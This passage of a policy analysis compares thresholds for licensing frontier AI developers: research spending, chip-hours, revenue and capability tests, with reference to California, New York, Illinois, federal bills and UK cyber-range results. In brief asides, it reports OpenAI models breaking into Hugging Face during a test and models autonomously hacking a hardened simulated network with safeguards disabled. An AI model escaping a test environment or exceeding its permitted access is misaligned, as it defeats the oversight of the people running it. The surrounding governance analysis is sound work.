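| Compute for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Anthropic figures are the roughest because they come from press reports, which are partly based on the company's own projections. Anthropic spent an estimated $6.8 billion on compute. Its research spending was between $4.1 billion and $7 billion, depending on how much of its staff and other costs went to research.

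### How small the final run is

Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

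For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started from the number of operations in each run and converted it to dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × fraction achieved × 3,600) × rental price per hour

The cost estimates are based on a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second, of which pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations could therefore cost $12 million to $56 million, so the estimated shares for final runs are rough. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. But even if OpenAI's true share were twice the estimate, 80 percent of its research compute would have gone to something other than final runs.

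This is a reason to count all research, because a threshold on the largest run leaves out the experiments in which a developer learns how to train its next model with less compute. Denain and Wu also conclude that a competitor who finds out which ideas worked could match the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. If the pattern is real, a spending trigger will catch leaders more reliably than imitators.

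### The $1 billion clause

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted sample wording for a spending trigger. An individual or entity would be a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development last calendar year, or plans to this year. Covered research means any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical human.

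Because the clause covers planned spending, it can require a company to get a license before it spends the money. A company that raises $2 billion in January may have spent nothing the year before, but its budget and chip contracts show what it intends to do. If the clause counted only past spending, the company could work unlicensed for its whole first year. Companies can understate their plans, so a treaty should also require them to apply when their actual spending approaches the limit.

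The definition of covered research excludes the cost of serving customers. It also excludes narrow systems, such as one that a retailer uses to forecast how much stock its shops need. Because the definition includes the word "foreseeable", a company cannot avoid coverage by denying that it wants a general system. A company could still argue at length about which of its projects aim at human-level reasoning.

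Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, because they want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They note that the simplest robust definition would count all work by AI companies. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and public access, but would still rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Erring toward overcounting suits a coverage rule even better, because the definition is only used to determine whether total spending exceeds $1 billion.

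Exempting safety research from the spending total would rarely change whether an organization needs a license. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in one week in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If other developers are similar, the exemption would matter only to those just above the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider counting compute spending alone, or combining the two measures.

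### Which developers the clause would cover

The argument for using annual spending as the trigger is that frontier research is expensive, developers' spending changes more slowly than their models do, and auditors can check the accounts.

Most of the test firms support the premise about expense. A spends $25 billion a year on AI research, B spends $3 billion and C spends $2 billion, so all three would need a license. D spends $0.3 billion and would not. C is the most useful case because it has no customers or public model, so a regulator who watched only the market might not know about it. B would need a license even though its efficient methods would exempt it under a threshold of 10^26 operations.

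The clause doesn't cover E, which has a model near the frontier and spends $50 million a year. It also stops covering F, unless the rule counts spending from earlier calendar years. Low budgets are realistic, since at the rates in the table, MiniMax would have spent a total of about $420 million in a full year and Z.ai about $620 million.

A billion dollars also buys about 7×10^26 operations, if 10^26 cost $140 million. A developer that already knew the right methods and put nearly all its money into one run could stay below the threshold and still exceed A's largest run. If it divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs would total about 7×10^25 operations, as many as B's largest run. The premise about expense is therefore true mainly of firms that have to discover the methods themselves.

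Compute spending has risen quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's premise can still hold despite these figures, because a coverage rule needs a stable list of companies more than stable budgets. A company that spends $10 billion stays on the list if its budget halves or doubles. But as the leaders spend more, a fixed threshold covers developers further and further behind them. One billion dollars was about a quarter of Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to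 R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research, so it spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited figures, which is why Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. A licensing authority could require private companies to provide the same figures confidentially.

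A licensing body could learn much less about spending at a state laboratory that publishes no accounts than at a company that does. Suppose a defense ministry runs the laboratory with civil servants as researchers, electricity from a state utility, and chips from another ministry's stock. Even an honest official might not know what the laboratory costs, and a rival government would have little reason to believe any figure the official gave.

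### Turning research into dollars

Even if a developer discloses all its spending, the annual total depends on how it pays for its chips and how the rule counts the payment. Suppose it buys 67,000 chips for $2 billion and uses them for four years. If the rule counts cash payments, the developer spends $2 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. If the rule spreads the cost over the chips' working life, as accountants usually do, the developer spends $500 million a year and never reaches the threshold. If it rents the same chips at $2 an hour each, it spends nearly $1.2 billion a year and needs a license every year.

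Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so both companies mostly rent. Z.ai owns some equipment, and Denain and Wu point out that its published figure for research compute leaves that equipment out. A treaty could treat owned and rented chips the same way by valuing every chip-hour at a market rental price.

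The same rule would cover chips that an investor provides. A cloud company might supply computing in return for shares, and the developer would then report little spending. Suppliers already help to finance the industry in other ways. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a purchase that a chip company backs financially.

Salaries distort comparisons between countries, because the same researcher may cost several times as much in San Francisco as in Beijing. Many developers also pay their staff partly in shares. Epoch AI includes this pay in its expense figures, so a company's measured spending could rise with the value of its shares, without any extra research. Counting only compute would avoid both problems.

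Whether a firm needs a license can also depend on the exchange rate. Denain and Wu converted Z.ai's figures at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the average for 2025. At that rate, a developer that spends 7.1 billion yuan spends $986 million and is exempt. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the same budget is $1.014 billion, and the developer needs a license. Under a treaty, each year's rate would need to be announced in advance.

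A fixed sum buys more computation every year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the cost of compute as plummeting while total spending climbs, because usage grows even faster. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a developer spending just under the $1 billion threshold each year could perform four times as much computation after four years. Better algorithms would let it accomplish more with each operation. Raising the threshold with inflation, as many laws do, would let developers below it buy even more computation.

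Ball and Ramakrishnan cite other American doctrines, besides banking law's tests of common control, that could be used against developers that split their research among several companies. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold a company's owners responsible for its obligations. In bankruptcy, they can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law treats nominally separate firms as a single employer if they operate as an integrated enterprise.

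These doctrines suit subsidiaries better than independent partners. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the American research group AI Futures Project, describes how an outside company could generate synthetic data for a developer and send it back. If the developer pays for the data, the payment can count toward its annual spending. But three independent firms that each spend $700 million and share everything they learn have about the same resources as C, and none of them would need a license. A treaty could close this gap by adding up the budgets of organizations that develop a model together.

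### Counting chip-hours instead

A treaty could avoid the questions about salaries, currencies and ownership by counting chip-hours, with one chip running for one hour counting as one chip-hour. Since chips differ in speed, the treaty would have to convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100 and compares chips by the number of 8-bit operations per second in their specifications, so a chip with four times the H100's rated speed counts as four. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours, or about 57,000 H100s running all year.

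Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies could report such figures in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by the AI Futures Project in November. Their proposal is meant to slow AI development by shifting compute away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, how many hours it took and which type of chip it used. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and estimate how much capacity was idle. It would publish the resulting shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19 percent.

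The log has to record individual jobs because the same chips are used for different work at different times. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to Axios. The company has also suggested this kind of reporting. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on Anthropic's use of compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

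Dean and Larsen treat how to count research compute and how to limit their scheme to frontier companies as separate questions. A licensing treaty could use the count to set its threshold, and require a license from any group of companies that uses more than, say, 500 million H100-hours a year for capabilities research. A threshold based on *total* chip-hours would be much less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so such a threshold would cover many organizations that only run models or rent out chips.

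Companies near the limit would have reasons to cheat. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies did, but only with stronger checks than their basic method includes. The tricks that worry them most include doing research on another company's chips and labeling capabilities research as something else. If the error were 6 percent of the reported figure, a developer that declared 480 million hours might have used 509 million. An error of that size would make no difference to A.

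Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that there are no others. An organization that has never applied for a license has no auditor, so inspectors would have to find it through records of chip sales, cloud contracts and electricity use.

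This is still a better way to assess the state laboratory than asking for its budget. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 57,000 H100s draw some 80 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But newer chips do the same work with less power. Inspectors would also need the logs to tell frontier research from the ministry's other uses of AI, and a government may refuse to hand them over.

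A threshold set in H100-hours doesn't loosen as chips get cheaper, but better algorithms still let developers do more with each hour. It also doesn't address E, which could afford at most 25 million H100-hours a year.

### Earlier cost floors

American legislators have tried tests based on cost. Critics of California's SB 1047 objected that its threshold of 10^26 operations would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. A later amendment therefore exempted models whose training compute cost less than $100 million. The bill valued the compute at average cloud prices, whether or not the developer owned its chips.

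At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the cost floor exempts no developer that reaches the compute threshold. If the price of an operation halved, that run would cost $70 million, and a developer could use up to about 1.4×10^26 operations before the law applied. The amendment would in effect have raised the compute threshold as prices fell.

A $100 million floor for one training run and a $1 billion trigger for a year's research compute are equivalent if a developer carries out one large run a year and its final run takes 10 percent of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024. If the final run takes 22.6 percent, as at MiniMax, a $100 million run implies only about $440 million of research compute, so the floor would cover an imitator that the yearly trigger misses.

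The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a large developer as an organization that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

A month later Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law for the largest developers. It suggested covering those with yearly revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Firm C, which has no revenue, would be covered only because of its spending. Capital spending would be a poor test for a license, since a company can spend $1 billion on data centers for other firms without training a model. Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. New York dropped its spending test before the RAISE Act took effect and, like California, now identifies large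 developers by revenue of more than $500 million.

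## Revenue

SB 53 uses revenue to separate "large" frontier developers from the rest. According to the text on CounselStack, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue (income before costs) in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. A developer must also have passed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so revenue alone does not bring a company under the law.

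Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its revenue. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

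Only a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. The company must also summarize its risk assessments with each release. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

Revenue also determines who can be fined. In *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a penalty of up to $1 million for large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking that penalty.

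### From $100 million to $500 million

When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, it defined large developers by compute alone. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a second condition, annual revenue of more than $100 million. The committee's analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025) explains that compute was an imperfect way to decide whom to cover and that the new condition would spare smaller startups. The figure came from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

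The amendments also deleted a finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations covered only highly resourced developers. Although legislators exempted companies with little revenue, they kept a finding that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need more legislation.

By September the bill's revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. A second analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. However, the September version gave lighter duties to developers below the revenue threshold, while the July amendment would have excluded them from the definition of a large developer. Neither version's threshold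 seems to come from an estimate of how dangerous a company with that much revenue would be.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopt the same test, defining large frontier developers by 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028.

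Both laws contain something close to a developer license. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. New York's version identifies the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The state doesn't assess whether the company is fit to develop AI, so this is registration rather than licensing, but it is still a condition on development. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt.

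In mid-2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It covers frontier AI along with subjects such as education, layoffs and cybersecurity. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte's office describes it as part of the same broader framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill contains the rules for frontier developers, but its financial tests differ from those in the discussion draft.

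Under the discussion draft, a developer would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as even an ordinary frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out. None of the three state laws has this requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops it and creates three tiers based on revenue and AI development spending. The table shows the conditions in all five texts, each of which counts the revenue of affiliates.

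| Text | Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier | Over 10^26 | No test | No test |
| | Large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million last calendar year | No test |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier | Over 10^26 | No test | No test |
| | Large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million last calendar year | No test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier | Over 10^26 | No test | No test |
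| | Large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million last calendar year | No test |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million last calendar year | No test |
| | Large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million last calendar year | No test |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier | Over 10^26 | No test | No test |
| | Large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
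| | Very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents. Large ones would also have to register with the government, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would need a federally licensed organization to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate.

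The bill's emergency power has no financial condition. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could temporarily stop any frontier developer from developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors do use revenue to decide which developers must write frameworks and pay auditors. A license is closer to the emergency power because it is also meant to control whether development goes ahead.

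The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What revenue measures

Legislators can use revenue as an imperfect measure of whether a company can afford to comply and of how widely its products are used.

If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 5 percent for one that takes in $100 million. But a company can also pay its costs with investors' money. Firm C, the test firm with no revenue and a $2 billion research budget, would spend only 0.25 percent of that budget on compliance. Its budget is a much better guide than its revenue to what it can afford.

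Revenue is a partial indicator of a developer's reach, because a company that sells more usually has more customers, so a fault in its model can affect more people. But a developer can also reach millions of people with a free model. The EU's AI Act measures reach more directly. Among other factors, its regulator may consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

Neither measure reflects the danger during development. Someone can steal a model before it has any customers, and an employee can sabotage safety work at a company with no sales. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and their escape had nothing to do with OpenAI's sales. A developer license is meant to control such risks before there is a product to sell.

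Revenue has practical advantages as a trigger. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts this year's training, but it may not know how much reinforcement learning a new model will need. Auditors routinely check revenue, and a company that wants to attract investors has little reason to understate it. If the only aim were a rule that companies could apply easily, revenue would probably be a better trigger than compute.

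A revenue threshold can take effect too late. Suppose a developer that has already trained a frontier model begins selling it in January 2027 and takes in $60 million a month. Its revenue passes $500 million in September, but it doesn't become a large frontier developer in California until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate each developer's figures on the first day of every month. If this developer had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would count as large on February 1, 2027. That is an improvement, but the developer would still have trained its first model before it had any revenue to count.

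"Gross revenue" is also ambiguous when a developer sells through another company. If customers pay $600 million for a developer's model through a cloud company that keeps a quarter, the developer might record $600 million or $450 million, depending on which company accountants treat as the seller. Only the higher figure would make it a large frontier developer, so a treaty would have to specify which one counts.

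### Firms C and D and their real counterparts

If revenue alone triggered the license, the requirement would apply to the wrong firms. With a threshold of $500 million, firm D, the retailer whose best model is two years behind, would need a license because its revenue is $80 billion. Firm C, which has a frontier model, would not need one as long as it sold nothing.

The laws in the table avoid the error about D by also requiring a large training run, but they do less about C. Its run of 2×10^26 operations makes it a frontier developer in California, but it doesn't have to produce a model report until it releases a model, and it doesn't have to produce a framework. The oddest gap is in California's rule on internal use, which requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks that arise when developers use their own models. C uses its model only internally, yet it is exempt because it has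 no customers.

The Great American AI Act would not count C as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would, but only in the lowest tier. If C kept spending $2 billion a year for three years, its total of $6 billion would be six times the minimum for a large developer. It would still not qualify as one, because a large developer must also have over $50 million in revenue.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, has come close to C's position. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product, and it had said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. If it kept to that plan and succeeded, a license requirement based on sales would apply only after it had built a superintelligence, potentially the most dangerous kind of AI system yet proposed.

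Anthropic is a milder example. Its chief executive has said that its revenue grew from zero to about $100 million during 2023. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models. If licenses were required only of companies with at least $500 million in revenue the preceding year, Anthropic would not have needed one in 2024.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai are also influential in the field despite their low revenue, because their open models are among the strongest anyone can download. In the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings, MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai reported 191 million yuan, or about $27 million, for the first half. According to Epoch AI, each company spent more than $310 million over the same period its revenue figure covers. Both companies' revenue is far below California's threshold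 for large developers.

Z.ai's training compute probably also falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If final training runs took 12.3 percent of the company's $183 million in research compute, they cost about $22 million. At $140 million for 10^26 operations, that would pay for about 1.6×10^25. The revenue test therefore makes little difference to Z.ai while the compute threshold is 10^26, but it could decide whether the company needed a license if a treaty lowered the threshold to 10^25.

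Apple and IBM are closer to D. Apple had more than $400 billion in revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, but in January 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini would be the basis for its next generation of models. IBM had revenue of nearly $63 billion in 2024, and its Granite models are mostly small ones for business tasks. Both companies develop AI and could easily afford to comply with a license, but their sales of phones, software and consulting are very weak evidence of whether they need one.

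### Revenue as a second filter

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's expert working group published in June 2025, makes essentially the same objection. It warns that thresholds on developers may fail to separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business. Revenue thresholds are especially prone to this problem. If D opened more shops and left its AI research unchanged, its revenue would rise but its AI would be no more dangerous.

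A defender of SB 53 can reply that the law applies its revenue test only to developers that have passed the compute threshold, so a company that just sells groceries or phones is never covered. The working group thought that compute thresholds, if states use them at all, may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply, and it doubted that any single measure would be adequate. On this view, the law uses compute to identify developers that might be dangerous, then revenue to pick out those that can bear the heavier duties.

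The reply works for D if the compute threshold is high enough. D's largest run used 2×10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would exclude it whatever its revenue. But at the threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic has proposed, D would meet both tests and count as a large frontier developer. Lowering the compute threshold further will cover more ordinary businesses, and the revenue test can't exclude them because their revenue is high.

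The reply doesn't help with C. When a law covers only developers that meet two tests, the second test can only remove companies that the first one covered. Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold will therefore never bring in a developer that the threshold missed, such as B, and it removes C, which the threshold correctly covered. The revenue test does protect startups that train a large model but pose little danger, and David Sacks's complaint about compliance costs shows why legislators want that protection. But it exempts those startups because they lack sales, so it exempts C for the same reason.

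Exempting C matters more under a licensing system than under SB 53. California's law leaves smaller frontier developers with some duties, and putting a company in the wrong tier mostly means the public learns less about it. If a treaty used the same test to decide who needs a license, C could train its next model without seeking approval.

Revenue would be more useful for setting the price of a license than for deciding who needs one. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its AI office. A treaty could make license fees and fines rise with revenue, so that a high-revenue developer pays far more than a startup with the same legal duties. The treaty could also fund technical help for developers that would struggle with the paperwork. These measures would address much of the concern about burdening startups without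 exempting a laboratory just because its investors are willing to wait for revenue.

### Nonprofits, parent companies and states

The revenue test works best for an independent company that sells things. For other organizations, the same research can produce very different revenue.

Suppose C were a nonprofit and a donor gave it $2 billion a year. Under American accounting rules, gifts to a nonprofit usually count as revenue, so C's revenue would be four times the $500 million threshold. If investors gave the same $2 billion to a company in return for shares, none of it would be revenue. The researchers, chips and model could be identical in both cases. A treaty could count both donations and investment, but the threshold would then apply to a developer's funding instead of its revenue.

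A laboratory that belongs to a larger company may get its revenue from within the group rather than from outside customers. DeepMind's main British company reported turnover of £826 million for 2020, which came from research for other companies in the Alphabet group. If Alphabet had covered DeepMind's costs directly instead of paying for research, the company could have reported almost no turnover for the same work. Counting the revenue of affiliates solves most of this problem, because Alphabet's revenue is far above any of the thresholds.

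The rule on affiliates needs careful wording. Suppose a parent company sells $400 million of goods and pays its laboratory $200 million for research. The total is $600 million if a regulator adds the two companies' revenue, but $400 million if it leaves out payments within the group, as consolidated accounts do, and then the laboratory doesn't count as large. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate has a different problem. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake, since California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

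A $500 million revenue threshold that counts companies under common control could be hard to apply abroad. For example, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded and financed DeepSeek, and Liang Wenfeng has controlled both, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total. Whether that total passes $500 million could depend on whether the fund reports only the fees it charges clients or also the profits it makes by investing its own money. Other governments would find it hard to check either figure because both firms are private.

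The revenue test gives almost no guidance on state laboratories. Their money usually comes from a government budget, which one accountant might call revenue and another a transfer within the state. If the rule treats everything the government controls as an affiliate, tax revenue counts too, and almost any country's laboratory would meet the test. If the rule counts only sales, a defense ministry could have no revenue even if it trained the world's largest model.

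New York and Illinois exclude government bodies by defining a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. These exclusions may make sense in a state law aimed at companies, but in a treaty they would let a government run its most dangerous project without a license by moving it from a licensed company into a ministry.

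## Capability of the models produced

Under a capability trigger, an organization would need a license if it has made, or is about to make, a model that can do certain things. For example, a treaty could cover any organization that has developed a model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, or that has good reason to expect its next model will. Inspectors could test a government laboratory's model just as they would test a company's, even if the laboratory has no revenue and publishes no accounts.

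### Absolute, relative and index tests

A model passes an absolute test if it can do a fixed task, however good other models are. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes one way to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps, give the model to only some of the novices, and compare the two groups' success rates. Suppose 10 percent of 50 novices succeed without the model and 30 percent of another 50 succeed with it. The model seems to add 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. If the treaty's threshold were 15 points, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had reached it.

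A relative test compares a model with the best ones available, as in the EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities". The gap can be measured in time. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a treaty required a license for every developer within six months of the leader, it would be unclear from this estimate whether the developers of those two models needed one, because the range extends to both sides of the limit.

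An index combines many tests into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on a statistical model by Ho and colleagues. It estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), so that they best fit this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the index can compare models that took different tests, and new benchmarks can replace those that every leading model has solved.

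The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4, so a threshold of 155 would fall inside the interval. An index also averages over many skills, so a model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else could score well below the threshold and still be dangerous.

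### The case for testing capability

The argument for this trigger is that harm depends on what a model can do, while compute, spending and revenue are only indirect measures of that and can be badly misleading. Anthropic's efficient models are one example, and much smaller companies are also finding ways to train with less compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the startup Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. It also reports that a second model, trained with ten times as much compute as the first for about $4 million, predicted text better than every publicly available open base model. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 operations and Magic says its first run used half as many, so the larger run would be around 1.6×10^24, less than 2 percent of California's threshold.

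Magic's result shows that a large budget may soon be a poor indicator of who has a strong model. The result doesn't show that the company could build a dangerous agent, because it concerns a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

Drafters can also choose the test that fits the license's purpose, using an absolute test to control a fixed level of danger or a relative one to govern whoever leads the field.

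A capability trigger only has to identify organizations that could do severe harm, because the conditions of the license can deal with how careful they are. Differences in security are therefore a weak objection to the trigger, even though two developers with identical models can pose very different risks if only one guards its servers well.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States has already adopted a capability trigger, though not for a license. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order tells the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities (DLA Piper, 2026). They must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They act through bodies that include the National Security Agency, which, according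 to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), administers the benchmarks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for defining the term.

Formally, the developer of a covered model has few obligations. The framework is voluntary, although Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access when they plan releases. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, notes that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) reported that the government was close to a final framework three days before the deadline, but that what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary were still open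 questions.

Keeping such a test secret prevents developers from training a model on the questions, but it would cause problems in a treaty. A developer couldn't work out beforehand whether its next model would pass, and a rival government would have no reason to trust a result from a test it had never seen. States could instead give the test to a joint staff. Government testing bodies already have a network for agreeing on methods, which met in Seoul in July 2026, but agreeing on methods is much easier than sharing secret hacking tests. The American order also considers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

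### A hard test that lasted one attempt

The UK institute's recent work shows how quickly models can pass a fixed test. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for them to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company with weak defenses. The institute's next ranges were harder, and the hardest was Zero Energy.

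Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the cyber range Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it and published the results on December 1.

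| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

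Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both make it harder to say how the models would do against a real company. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were also switched off. Testing without safeguards is right for a licensing decision because a thief who copied the model could remove them, and OpenAI itself had reduced or disabled them in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

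An absolute test is not necessarily flawed if models pass it sooner than anyone expected. If the danger is the ability to break into hardened networks, every developer with that ability should need a license, even if there are soon thirty of them. But once many developers pass, the test no longer shows which of them are ahead, and anyone who wants to know that has to keep building harder tests. One test range took five months to build and was obsolete after its first use. Amending a treaty would take much longer, so the treaty should name a body that can replace the tests and should not specify them itself.

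### Licensing a capability that doesn't exist yet

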